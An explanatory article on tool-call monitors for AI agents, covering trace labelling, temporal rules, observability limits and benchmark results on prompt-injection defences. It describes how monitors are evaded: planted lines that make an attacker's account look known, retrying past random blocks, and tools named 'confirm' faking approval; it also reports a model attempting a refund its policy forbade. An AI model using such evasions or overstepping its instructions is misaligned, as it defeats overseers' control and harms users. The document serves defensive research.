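# What tool-call monitors for AI agents miss: argument values, meaning, combined steps and unseen effects

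## What a tool-call monitor records and checks

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools. A tool is a function that other software offers to the model, such as searching a mailbox, transferring money or running a command. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the function and gives a value for each of its arguments. The software around the model, called the host, executes the function and returns the result to the model as text. The model reads the result and either writes another call or stops. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent by which functions it chooses to invoke, with what arguments and in what order.

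Tool calls are also where an agent can do damage. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that a model's reasoning has external effects only through the calls it issues. Checking those calls can therefore stop a bad payment even if no one understands why the model proposed it. A program called a trace monitor performs this check by reading the record of the agent's calls so far and allowing, blocking or flagging each new one. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) survey the other controls that work alongside it, including credentials that limit what an agent may access and systems that track where sensitive data flows.

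A trace monitor is an ordinary program with written rules, and its appeal is that it always returns the same verdict on the same record. Many companies instead ask a second language model to review each command, but that model is probabilistic, and *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) notes that hostile text can mislead it too. The drawback of a trace monitor is that its verdict depends only on the record and the rules.

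### The record

Suppose an AI office assistant has five tools. It can read mail (`read_inbox`), look up past payments (`get_transactions`), send money (`send_money`), send email (`send_email`) and run anything a person could type at a computer's command line (`run_shell`). The user asks it to pay a supplier's March invoice. The assistant calls `read_inbox` and receives the messages, calls `get_transactions` and receives a list of past payments, and then proposes a `send_money` call with an account number and an amount.

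*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each tool call as four items: the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position in the sequence. Kekatos and colleagues add the messages between user and assistant. This ordered record is the trace. The run is everything that happens while the agent does the task, recorded or not. If `run_shell` starts a script that opens a network connection, the connection is part of the run, but the trace may hold only the command that started the script.

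Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a monitor of this kind in its AgentCore platform, with a more detailed record. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, an authorised call produces a request event containing the input values. If the tool succeeds, a response event follows, with the inputs and outputs. A denial or tool failure produces an error event. A rule's outcome can depend on which of these events it counts. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) repeats an AWS example in which three $2,000 transfers arrive together under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up the amounts in response events, the total is zero because no transfer has finished, and all three go through. If it adds up the amounts in request events, it stops the third.

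### One call, from proposal to result

Suppose the office has a rule that the user must confirm every payment. The agent proposes `send_money`, and the host intercepts the call before the tool runs. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) treats an intercepted call as untrusted data. The agent may write anything into the arguments, including a claim that the user has already agreed, so nothing in them counts as evidence. The monitor has the tool's name and two argument values, but no result yet. A rule about what a tool returns can therefore restrict later calls, but not the call that fetches the result.

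The next step, labelling, turns raw calls and results into predicates, which are yes-or-no statements such as financial(x) or approved(x). The method can be crude. Kekatos and colleagues match parts of tool names. A name that contains "send_money" or "transfer" marks a financial action, "delete" or "purge" a destructive one, and "confirm" or "consent" an approval. Their first version mistook some read-only look-ups for financial actions, so they added an exclusion for names that begin with "get_", "list_" and similar prefixes. Xiao and colleagues use predicates that test whether an argument matches a pattern, whether a value is in an allowed set, or how often the agent has already called a tool. Sankar and colleagues look outside the trace and query the shop's live database to check predicates such as "this order belongs to this customer". Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, also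 track objects from call to call, so a rule can refer to the particular file that one tool produced and another used.

The monitor then evaluates the rules. Elkoussy and Perez's monitor appends the proposed call to the trace as though it had happened and checks the extended trace. Sankar and colleagues' system allows a call only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds and no prohibition applies. It also refuses the call if data is missing or malformed, because otherwise a condition such as "the recipient is not on the blocklist" could come out true because the blocklist had failed to load.

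Here the trace contains no confirmation, so the monitor blocks the call. Sankar and colleagues send the agent the name of the failed rule and a hint to ask the customer to confirm. The agent can then get the confirmation and issue the call again. A monitor can also respond more mildly. Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a severity, which ranges from a log entry through a warning to a block, and AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a log-only mode that shows operators what a rule would have decided before they enforce it.

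Once the monitor allows the call, the host runs the tool and adds the result to the trace. Sankar and colleagues also write an entry before execution, so that a single-use operation cannot run twice while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown.

### Rules about the past

A monitor that checks a call before it runs can use only what has happened so far. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of a rule that the agent must eventually close every file it opens. No proposed call can permanently break this rule, because a later call might still close the file, so they leave such rules for scoring after the run. Li and colleagues trace this limit to Schneider's theory of execution monitors, which can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation occurs at a definite point that the monitor can detect.

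Rules for live blocking therefore mostly look backward. Temporal logic, a logic for statements whose truth changes along a sequence, has three operators that do most of this work. Practical Alloy's *A temporal logic primer*, part of an online textbook for the modelling language Alloy, defines them at a position i of a trace:

- "previous P" holds if i is not the first position and P held at position i − 1 (Alloy's own word for it is "before");
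- "once P" holds if P held at some position j ≤ i;
- "P since Q" holds if Q held at some position j ≤ i and P has held at every position after j, up to and including i.

The choice of operator determines which payments an approval covers. With "previous approved", the approval must be the last event before the payment, so even a harmless look at the inbox in between invalidates it. Sankar and colleagues relax this requirement by letting the operator count only events about the same customer, conversation or resource. With "once approved", a single approval covers every later payment in the trace. The condition "no payment has completed since the last approval" limits each approval to one payment. The AWS documentation contains a rule of this kind, with a one-hour limit on the approval.

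Because the definition uses j ≤ i, "once" includes the present. Suppose an operator wants a one-minute pause between transfers and writes a rule that forbids a transfer if a transfer request occurred within the last minute. The request being checked counts as one, so the rule blocks every transfer. AWS avoids this by matching on responses, because the current request has no response yet.

Kekatos and colleagues write their rule for irreversible actions with "once":

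always, for every a: destructive(a) → once approved(a)

Whenever the agent takes a destructive action on *a*, the trace must already contain an approval for *a*. The test uses STAC, a public collection of 483 recorded attack chains against tool-using agents. Chain 395 has four calls, and the right half of the table shows them with the last two swapped.

| Position | Chain 395 as recorded | Predicate | Last two calls swapped | Predicate |
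|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_db` | none | `search_db` | none |
| 2 | `read` | none | `read` | none |
| 3 | `confirm_for_deletion` | approved | `delete` | destructive |
| 4 | `delete` | destructive | `confirm_for_deletion` | approved |

In the recorded order, the approval comes before the deletion, so the trace passes. If the two are swapped, the trace fails at position 3, where a live monitor would block the deletion, and the approval one step later does not reverse the failure. STAC also contains a recorded failure of a related rule, which requires approval before data leaves the system. The failure is in Chain 0, which includes an export but no approval.

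The monitor evaluated the rule correctly on chain 395 but let an attack through, because the agent had earlier called a tool with "confirm" in its name. Every chain in STAC is an attack, and its final call is the harmful one. This version of the rule also doesn't check which action was approved. The labelling discards the arguments, so a stands for the whole chain, and an approval to delete one record would cover the deletion of any other. Stricter rules require the approval to match the action. One AWS example permits a sale of shares only if an approval within the previous hour named the same stock and the same number of shares.

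### Four classes of policy

Kekatos and colleagues sort policies by what a monitor needs to decide whether a policy was violated. The examples below apply their classes to the office assistant.

| Class | Example | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Current call alone ("action-local") | No single payment above 1,000 | The tool's name and argument values |
| Relation to earlier data ("relational") | Pay only accounts that an earlier transaction lookup returned | Values from earlier results, matched against the current call |
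| Time limits ("metric") | Email a file outside the company only within 24 hours of the owner's consent | Timestamps |
| Meaning of text ("content-semantic") | Send no email that misstates what a customer owes | A judgement about free text |

Strictly defined, an action-sequence rule restricts which kinds of call may occur and in what order, so it covers only a small part of this table. From the action-local class, it can express conditions on the kind of call ("never run shell commands"). From the relational class, it can express only order ("look up transactions before sending money"). It cannot require that the payee be one of the accounts in the lookup, because that takes a variable that ranges over account numbers and links the two events. It also cannot limit the amount of a payment unless the labelling step has already made "payment above 1,000" a separate kind of call. Much of a rule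 language's apparent power therefore comes from the labelling.

To check time limits, a monitor needs timestamps in its record and a logic that supports time windows. Limits on totals and rates also require arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, notes that plain past-time logic cannot aggregate numbers. None of these extensions can check the meaning of free text, which Kekatos and colleagues place outside structural monitoring.

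Some commercial rule languages now check more than the current request. Cedar, the older AWS policy language, judges one request at a time, and InfoQ reports that the same request always gets the same answer whatever happened before it. Dogwood, which AWS released as open source in 2026, adds rules based on history, time windows, counts and sums. One policy in AWS's documentation permits a transfer only if the total over 24 hours stays below 60,000, a content filter finds no account number in the text, and the caller is not in a blocked group. The text condition depends entirely on the filter, a separate component that looks for a type of sensitive information and does not test whether the text is true.

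AWS limits the history to a single session and lets the caller supply the session's identifier, so the count restarts at zero when the caller opens a new session. AWS warns against treating such a count as a security control.

Four kinds of harm get past rules of this sort, and each can leave the monitor with the same observations that a harmless run would produce:

- A permitted call can carry a harmful value or harmful text, as when the assistant pays an account number that a stranger's email supplied, or emails a customer a false statement.
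- Permitted steps can combine into a harm that no single call reveals: in an example from Sistla and colleagues, the upload of a status report is harmless until another command copies a confidential inventory into that report.
- An effect can occur without ever entering the trace, and Li and colleagues acknowledge this for their own monitor, which has no access to what an opaque script computes internally.
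- A predicate can be true in the monitor while the fact it stands for is false, as when approved(x) holds because the agent called a tool named "confirm" and no person confirmed anything.

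## When two runs look the same to the monitor

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to free up space in a shared folder, and the assistant proposes a `run_shell` command that deletes `budget.xlsx`. The deletion is usually harmless because a backup server holds a second copy of the file. On days when the backup has failed, the command would destroy the only copy. In both cases, the trace contains the same user request, folder listing and proposed command.

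For a run r in which the agent has just proposed a call, let O(r) be everything the monitor can read at that moment. This includes the trace so far, the proposed call with its argument values, the results of any database queries the monitor makes, and whatever it has stored from earlier runs. O is the observation map. A run is harmful if executing the proposed call would cause the harm the operator wants to prevent, and harmless otherwise. A monitor M maps each observation to "allow" or "block", so its verdict on r is M(O(r)). A miss occurs when M allows a harmful run, and a false alarm occurs when it blocks a harmless one.

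**Claim.** If r is harmful, s is harmless and O(r) = O(s), then every monitor errs on at least one of them.

**Proof.** M receives the same input in both runs, so M(O(r)) = M(O(s)). If that verdict is "allow", M misses r. If it is "block", M raises a false alarm on s.

The proof does not depend on how M works. M could be a formula in temporal logic or a large language model that processes the trace for an hour. The pair r and s is a blind spot of the observation map, so every monitor that uses this map has it.

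M may also decide partly by chance, as a language model does when it samples its answer. Suppose it blocks with probability p on the shared observation. It then misses r with probability 1 − p and raises a false alarm on s with probability p, so

P(miss on r) + P(false alarm on s) = (1 − p) + p = 1.

With p = 0.95, the monitor misses only 5% of such harmful runs, but it blocks 95% of the harmless ones. An agent can also get past random blocking by retrying. If p = 0.5 and the monitor makes a fresh random choice each time, an agent that proposes the same call five times gets it through at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

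### The price of either answer

Suppose the monitor meets this observation in 300 runs, of which 30 are harmful and 270 harmless.

| Response to the shared observation | Harms that occur | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 30 | 0 |
| Block all | 0 | 270 |
| Block with probability 0.5 | 15 on average | 135 on average |

A monitor that allows all 300 is right 90% of the time but prevents no harm, while one that blocks all 300 prevents every harm but is wrong 90% of the time.

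Let H be the loss from a harm and B the loss from a needless block. The expected total loss is 30H(1 − p) + 270Bp. This is linear in p, so randomising never beats the better of allowing everything and blocking everything. Blocking everything gives the lower loss when H is more than nine times B. An operator would probably accept nine interrupted clean-ups to save a budget, but not to save an old draft. The factor of nine comes from the proportion of harmful runs, which the operator has to learn from another source, such as reports of lost files. If the harmful runs are attacks, an attacker can change that proportion.

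A statistical monitor trained on past incidents can do better only if something in the observation differs between harmful and harmless runs. Suppose the trace did include timestamps, and backups failed mostly at night, so that 18 of the 30 harmful runs happened at night but only 27 of the 270 harmless ones. A monitor that blocks deletions at night would stop 18 harms and block 27 harmless runs, which is far better than any row of the table. The gain comes entirely from the timestamp. The 12 harmful and 243 harmless daytime runs still look alike, and for them the two error probabilities still sum to 1.

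The general limit uses the total variation distance d, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Here the distributions are those of the observations in harmful runs and in harmless runs. "At night" has probability 0.6 in the first and 0.1 in the second, so d = 0.5. For every monitor,

miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − d.

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are averages of the same blocking probability over the two distributions, so they can differ by at most d. The night rule misses 40% of harmful runs and blocks 10% of harmless ones, which meets the bound exactly. More training data can help a monitor reach the bound, but lowering the bound requires observations that differ more between harmful and harmless runs.

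### Missing, ignored or mislabelled

A monitor may miss a problem because the trace lacks the information, because the rule ignores information that the trace has, or because the labelling step turns that information into a wrong predicate. A miss therefore does not prove that the monitor had a blind spot. Two tests distinguish these faults.

The first test is whether a harmless run could have produced exactly the same raw observation, before labelling. If so, the information is missing. If not, the observation contained the evidence, and the second test is to correct the predicates by hand, so that each has the value the trace supports, and evaluate the unchanged rule again. If the rule now blocks the call, the labelling was wrong. If it still allows the call, the rule doesn't use the evidence.

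| Fault | What the trace says about the file | What the tests show | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Nothing about backups | A harmless run gives the same observation | Obtain new information or change the system |
| Rule ignores the evidence | "Backups: 0" | The verdict stays wrong with correct predicates | Require a backup before deletion |
| Wrong labelling | "Backup: failed", which the labelling step turns into backed_up(x) because it matches the word "backup" | The verdict becomes right once the predicate is correct | Fix the labelling step |

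A better rule can separate any two runs whose traces differ, unless the labelling step removes the difference. Rules read the predicates that labelling produces, so if two different traces produce the same predicates, no rule over those predicates can separate them. The keyword labelling of Kekatos and colleagues, for example, discards the arguments and so treats approvals for two different records as the same. Fixing this requires changing the labelling, so someone who can edit only the rules cannot do it.

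*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a `send_email` call that is harmless when the text depends only on a public document, but unsafe when it depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. A monitor that reads only tool names can't distinguish the two calls. The paper's system, FORGE, therefore records which earlier messages and results may have influenced each event. One of its rules denies an email to an outside recipient if both untrusted input and sensitive data may have influenced it.

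FORGE treats any statement it cannot derive as false, so labelling errors can make it miss a violation or block a legitimate call. For example, the rule against leaking a sensitive file does not fire if nobody has marked the file as sensitive, and a rule that denies unapproved calls blocks an approved one if the approval was not recorded. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds only if the facts faithfully describe the events and the monitor checks each action before it takes effect.

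### Limits that older theory had already found

Some policies are out of reach even for a monitor that reads every step. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that watch a system's steps and stop it when it is about to violate a policy. Firewalls and most operating-system protections belong to this class. Such a mechanism has no information about the future or about what the system might have done instead. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which in Schneider's analysis meet three conditions:

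- The policy judges each execution on its own, without comparing it with others.
- If the policy rejects the beginning of an execution, it rejects every continuation too. Since the system might stop at any point, the monitor cannot tolerate a bad beginning in the hope of a good ending.
- The policy rejects every bad execution after a finite number of steps.

The rule "Never delete the only copy of a file" meets all three conditions, but the office monitor still cannot enforce it. The conditions concern the form of the policy, and enforcement also depends on the monitor's input being accurate. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. It works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, including any hidden deep inside the system.

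To enforce a policy, the monitor must also be able to prevent violations. A policy that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but no monitor can stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines the theory by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe.

Control engineers had studied incomplete observation earlier. In supervisory control theory, a machine or factory, called the plant, generates a string of events, and a supervisor can disable some of them. Lin and Wonham, in *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988), asked when a suitable supervisor exists if it can read only some of the events. The answer depends on a condition called observability, which Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems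 and its Supremal Sublanguages*, state in terms of "lookalike" strings. Let P erase the events that the supervisor cannot read, and let K be the set of permitted strings, including all their beginnings. K is observable if the following holds for all t and t′ in K with P(t) = P(t′), and for every event σ:

if tσ is in K and the plant can produce t′σ, then t′σ is in K.

In words, if two permitted histories look alike to the monitor, an event permitted after one must also be permitted after the other, unless it cannot happen there. The budget file example breaks this condition. Let t be the history in which the backup worked, t′ the history in which it failed, and σ the deletion. Then tσ is permitted, while t′σ is possible but forbidden.

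The theory also supplies the converse of the pair argument. A supervisor that permits exactly K exists if and only if K is observable and controllable, where controllable means that no event beyond the supervisor's control leads out of K. So for tool calls that the monitor can block, blind spots are the only obstacle in principle. If no harmful run shares an observation with a harmless one, a monitor that blocks exactly the observations of harmful runs makes no errors, although identifying those observations may still be very hard.

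Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, report that a computer can check observability in polynomial time when the languages have finite-state models. If the check fails, there may be no single least restrictive supervisor. Suppose a nightly job deletes old backups without leaving an entry in the trace. The operator can switch off the job and let the assistant delete files, or keep the job and forbid the assistant to delete files. Each arrangement protects the budget, but neither permits everything the other does. Combining their permissions fails because the monitor would have to allow a deletion before the job has run and block it afterwards, even though the trace is the same both times. Cai and colleagues restore a unique best solution by imposing a stricter condition than observability, but this condition rules out some behaviour that a supervisor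 could have safely permitted.

When a policy protects a secret, the verdict on one run can depend on runs that never took place. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) compares two programs. One arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, and the other always outputs the secret bit. The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If the secret is 1 and the output is 1, either program could have produced the trace. The first satisfies the policy, because it can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, but the second violates it. Even a complete trace of this run therefore can't show whether the program that produced it satisfies the policy.

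A trace property is a policy that sorts individual traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones, while a hyperproperty is a policy on the whole set of traces that a system can produce. "No secret influenced this output" is a hyperproperty because it depends on what the output would have been with a different secret. It therefore fails Schneider's condition that a policy must be evaluated on each execution separately. Monitors designed to stop leaks enforce something stricter, such as a ban on all messages after the agent has read a secret file. FORGE, for example, blocks an email that may depend on the file, even if the wording would have been the same without it.

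Testers can do more than monitors here because they can run the system again. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples requires that two runs with the same public starting state look the same to the public throughout. A single pair of runs can refute this, so a tester can run two copies side by side with different secrets and check the combined record for a difference in what the public sees. With a language model, two emails may differ just because the model samples its words. The tester then has to compare distributions of emails, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *PACE* that a finite sample cannot conclusively prove a difference between distributions.

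Removing the secret before the model reads it is a more practical safeguard. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) do this by removing fields from tool results. They claim only that the removed value was absent from that one execution, because an agent can sometimes infer it from the remaining data.

### Reviewing a tool before its first use

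Li, Wang and colleagues prove that an operator cannot safely inspect a tool once, approve it and stop checking its calls if the inspection has a blind spot. Their example is a skill, a reusable package of code and written instructions that an agent can load. The code always calls `send_email` with a text that the model composes. The harmless and malicious versions of the skill have the same code and interface, but their instructions differ. The harmless version tells the model to use a fixed template, while the malicious one tells it to copy a password or other credential into the text.

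A gate examines a skill and decides whether to keep checking its outgoing calls or to stop. The gate is sound if a change in the secret can never shift the distribution of what leaves through an unchecked call by more than a chosen limit, measured by total variation distance. The theorem applies when the review method gives the same judgment to a safe and a leaking version of a skill, and an attacker can produce a situation in which the leaking version exceeds the limit. A sound gate must then keep checking both versions, because it makes the same decision for both and stopping would let the leak through. This is the pair argument with misses ruled out in advance, so the safe version is checked unnecessarily.

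The theorem does not cover a reviewer who reads the instructions and correctly spots the request for the credential, because that reviewer can tell the two versions apart. It applies to reviews that automatically extract facts from the text only if an attacker can change the text's meaning without changing the extracted facts.

PACE, the system in the paper, therefore decides immediately before each call runs, when it has the actual argument values, the user's authenticated request and a record of what the agent has read. This makes O considerably larger, but still incomplete. Li, Wang and colleagues say that PACE does not yet cover paraphrased secrets, secrets split into fragments or hidden side effects of tools, among other things, and they do not claim to have ruled out every influence of a secret.

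Their ablation, an experiment that switches parts of a system on and off, shows how much the added information is worth. It tests three components:

- Path confinement blocks a risky call if the recorded data flows lead to it from untrusted or protected data.
- Capability and effect verification checks whether the user's request authorises the concrete effects of the call.
- Boundary adaptation reduces needless refusals.

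The experiment ran the same 1,167 cases under all eight combinations with one model, Qwen-3.8-27B, for a total of 9,336 scored outcomes. The table gives results on three public collections of agent tasks with planted attacks. Each cell shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the collection's own score for useful work.

| Components switched on | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | PASB |
|---|---|---|---|
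| None | 37.4 / 76.8 | 25.0 / 66.7 | 41.4 / 100 |
| Path confinement only | 0.0 / 13.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 0.0 |
| Capability and effect verification only | 0.0 / 64.6 | 1.7 / 36.7 | 0.0 / 100 |
| Path confinement plus capability and effect verification | 0.0 / 65.2 | 1.7 / 36.7 | 0.0 / 100 |
| All three | 0.0 / 67.2 | 0.0 / 33.3 | 0.0 / 100 |

Path confinement on its own stops the attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but it also stops most or all of the useful work. Li, Wang and colleagues explain that a recorded path shows only that an effect may occur, not whether the user requested the call or an attacker induced it. When the system also checks the user's request, it can tell many of these calls apart. On AgentDojo, the score for useful work then rises from 13.6 to 65.2, still with no successful attack.

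The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of information, because capability and effect verification switches on several mechanisms together. The full combination also showed no security benefit beyond what smaller combinations achieved. The loss of useful work varies with the tasks. Useful work fell by half on the AgentDyn tasks in this selection, but on the full benchmarks it was at most three points lower with PACE than with an undefended agent. In a smaller test, an automated search for attacks adapted to the defence succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without PACE and on none with it. All 30 targets lay outside what the user had authorised, which PACE can detect. The search did not try attacks that stay within the user's authority.

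### Blocking whatever is unclear

Many security systems deny every call that no rule expressly permits. If this default covers the deletion of `budget.xlsx`, it prevents all 30 harms but also blocks all 270 harmless runs. The monitor still cannot tell the harmful runs from the harmless ones, and the operator has decided in advance which error it will make. Schneider describes the extreme case of a policy that permits no execution. Because the system then does nothing, enforcing this policy also enforces every safety property.

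Denying by default also protects less than it seems to, because in FORGE the default applies only when no rule allows or denies the call. Suppose the operator has written a rule that lets the assistant delete files in the shared folder when the user asks for space. That rule permits all 300 deletions, including the 30 that cause harm. To prevent those 30, the operator would have to block the harmless runs too.

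The system built by Millstone and colleagues denies every call unless a rule from the data's owner allows it. They compared it with agents that had only written instructions, in 3,621 trials with four models. The share of trials in which protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden action went through, fell from 57.6% with instructions alone to 0.2% with the system. The share of tasks fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Counting only useful work done without such a failure or a disclosure, the restricted agents did better by an estimated 21.8 percentage points. Denial was worth the lost tasks in these tests, where more than half of the unrestricted trials went wrong. In the budget example only one run in ten is harmful, so the lost tasks could easily outweigh the harm prevented.

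Their system can also hold a call until someone outside the agent decides. This helps if the person has information that the monitor lacks. An office manager who looks at the backup server can approve the 270 harmless deletions and refuse the other 30. A manager who sees only the trace has no more information than the monitor, so the two error probabilities again sum to 1. The operator could instead have the host copy every file to safe storage before deleting it. All 300 deletions would then be harmless, so the monitor would not need to distinguish between them.

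## Permitted tools called with harmful argument values

An office assistant needs `send_money` to pay invoices, so its operator permits that tool. But two runs can call the same tools in the same order and differ only in an account number, which determines whether the money goes to a supplier or a thief.

Let N(r) be the sequence of tool names in a run r, including the call the agent has just proposed. A harmful run r and a harmless run s form an argument-level blind spot if N(r) = N(s) and the harm in r comes from an argument value. By the pair argument, every monitor that reads only tool names misjudges at least one of the two runs.

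To catch harmful argument values, a monitor has to read them and compare them with other information. The values are usually in the trace, but an account number alone doesn't show who owns the account or whether the user wants to pay that person.

| Kind of value | Harmless call | Harmful call to the same tool | What the monitor needs for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Pay the supplier | Pay a stranger | The payee the user meant, or a record of past payees |
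| Amount | Pay the 1,200 on the invoice | Pay 12,000 | The invoice, or a fixed limit |
| Scope | Delete one duplicate record | Delete every record | The records the user asked to delete |
| Destination | Email the payroll to the accountant | Email it to an outsider | A list of people who may receive it |
| Origin | Pay an account number that the user typed | Pay one that a stranger's email supplied | A record of where the number came from |

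A fixed limit on amounts is the easiest check because it needs only the current call, but it is crude. A limit of 5,000 allows a payment of 4,900 on an invoice for 1,200. Checking a value's origin is harder because the same digits can come from the user or from a stranger. Monitors still often check origin as a substitute for identity, since they can verify that a number came from a source the user trusts but not that it belongs to the person the user has in mind.

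### Two payments with the same three calls

Kekatos and colleagues describe such a pair of runs from AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks with planted attacks. Both runs call `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, the transaction history lists the supplier's account, and the money goes to that account. In the attacked run, the inbox holds a planted instruction to "pay the March difference". The history is the same, but the money goes to an account that appears only in the email.

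A rule about the last call alone can't separate these runs unless the operator has already listed every acceptable account. A rule that also uses the history can:

always, for every p: transfer(p) → once known_payee(p)

Here p stands for any account number, and known_payee(p) becomes true when p appears as a sender or recipient in account data. The rule allows the supplier's payment and blocks the attacker's.

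To measure how well such rules work, Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, which publishes about 36,700 runs labelled by whether the attacker's task succeeded and whether the user's task did. They turned the tool calls into predicates, evaluated the rules and compared the verdicts with the labels. They wrote the rules in metric first-order temporal logic, which adds variables and time limits to operators such as "once", and evaluated them with an unmodified version of MonPoly, an existing monitor for that logic.

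The researchers ran MonPoly on the STAC attack chains and on hand-written logs with timestamps. For the payee and email rules on AgentDojo, the paper lists Python scripts that perform the checks. On STAC, MonPoly and the researchers' own implementation flagged the same chains, so the choice of engine probably matters little.

Replaying the same runs tests every rule on identical behaviour, so differences between rules can't come from changes in how the model acts. But replay can't show what a live agent would do after a block. The agent might ask the user, or look for another way to send the money. A false alarm in this study is a harmless run in which the rule fired, and nobody re-ran the task to check whether a block would have made it fail.

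### What the payee rule gains and loses

The broad payment rule flags any payment without an earlier approval. AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so this rule flags every payment. The narrower payee rule flags only payments to unknown accounts. For email, the broad rule flags any export of data, and the narrow rule flags only email to an address that no earlier tool result listed as a contact. The table gives results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

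| Tasks | What the rule flags | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any payment | 79.2% [75.7, 82.3] | 44.0% [26.7, 62.9] |
| Banking | Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% [66.1, 73.6] | 24.0% [11.5, 43.4] |
| Office work | Any export | 42.5% [38.3, 46.8] | 15.2% [7.6, 28.2] |
| Office work | Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% [35.1, 43.5] | 10.9% [4.7, 23.0] |

The banking rates come from 576 successful attacks and 25 harmless runs, and the office rates from 518 attacks and 46 harmless runs. On the banking tasks, the payee rule reduced false alarms from 11 runs to 6, but it missed 173 attacks. The broad rule also missed 120 of these. In the other 53, the agent took a financial action but did not pay an account that the payee rule counted as unknown.

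With so few harmless runs, the intervals for the false-alarm rates are wide and overlap. Kekatos and colleagues therefore pooled 700 harmless banking runs from all the models in AgentDojo. The narrower payee rule removed the flag from 75 of them and added none. They report a tiny p-value for this, but the payee rule can fire only where the broad rule fires, so the number of flags could not have risen. The size of the drop is more informative. The false-alarm rate fell by 20 percentage points for GPT-4o, but the median drop across 22 sets of runs from different models was only 8 points.

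The gain also depended on correct labelling: the payee rule showed no advantage until the researchers stopped counting read-only look-ups as financial actions.

A flag from the payee rule is still weak evidence of an attack. Suppose 10 of 1,000 banking runs are attacks. At the measured rates, the rule would flag 7 of the 10 attacks and about 238 of the 990 harmless runs, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct. An operator could reasonably use the rule to ask the user to confirm a new payee, but probably not to refuse payments.

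*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested live agents with controlled access to real email, chat and web services and to a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited test balance. The attackers' goals included an unauthorised transfer from the wallet. Across all goals, the attack success rate ranged from 10.7% to 29.6% among the five models tested.

For one model, GPT-5.3-Codex, Zhao and colleagues then added a filter on incoming text and a check on each proposed call. Together these stopped every harmful outcome in the test and interrupted 1.00% of 899 harmless calls. If each harmless call carried an independent 1% risk of interruption, a task with 20 harmless calls would have about an 18% chance of at least one interruption. The researchers tailored the defence to their own benchmark and warn against reading the result as a general safety claim.

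### A history that outsiders can write into

The payee rule works only if the history is genuine, but outsiders write part of what the agent reads. Kekatos and colleagues tested whether planted text could make an attacker's account look known. They took each attack the rule had flagged, added one line naming the attacker's account or address, and ran the rule again. The most effective forms of planted text reversed 94.0% of the 403 verdicts on payees and 99.0% of the 203 verdicts on email recipients. The text changed how the monitor labelled the account or address, so it didn't have to deceive the model.

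Accepting account numbers only from tool results fails as a defense because hostile text can arrive in a tool result, for example when a tool fetches an email. The email rule already had this restriction when 99% of its verdicts flipped.

The repair that worked counts a payee as known only if a lookup the agent issued returned the account number. With this predicate, the same planted lines reversed no verdicts. The detection and false-alarm rates stayed exactly the same, so an evaluation without an attacker would have rated the vulnerable and repaired predicates as equally good.

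The result applies only to the text planted in the test. An attacker who can forge the lookup or controls the tool that answers it can still create a false record. The history can also include accounts the user doesn't want to pay today. Kekatos and colleagues propose three further conditions: a trusted contact must predate the session, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and the user must explicitly confirm a new payee. They could not test these conditions because the recorded runs lack the necessary fields.

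### Checking a value against live records

A monitor may also need facts that the conversation never mentioned. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an online shop that sends refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions stated the policy.

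Their system, Agent-C, attaches a condition to the refund tool:

payment_method_same(order, payment) or payment contains "gift_card"

The shop's developers supply the function payment_method_same, which reads the order record and changes nothing. When the model proposes a refund, Agent-C runs this function on the order and payment method in the call, then appends the call and the function's result to the trace. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, checks whether the extended trace can still satisfy the specification. If it can't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. In the PayPal case, the agent refused the refund and transferred the customer to a human.

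Agent-C checks identity in the same way. It lets the agent read an order only if an earlier lookup identified the customer and the database lists that customer as the order's owner.

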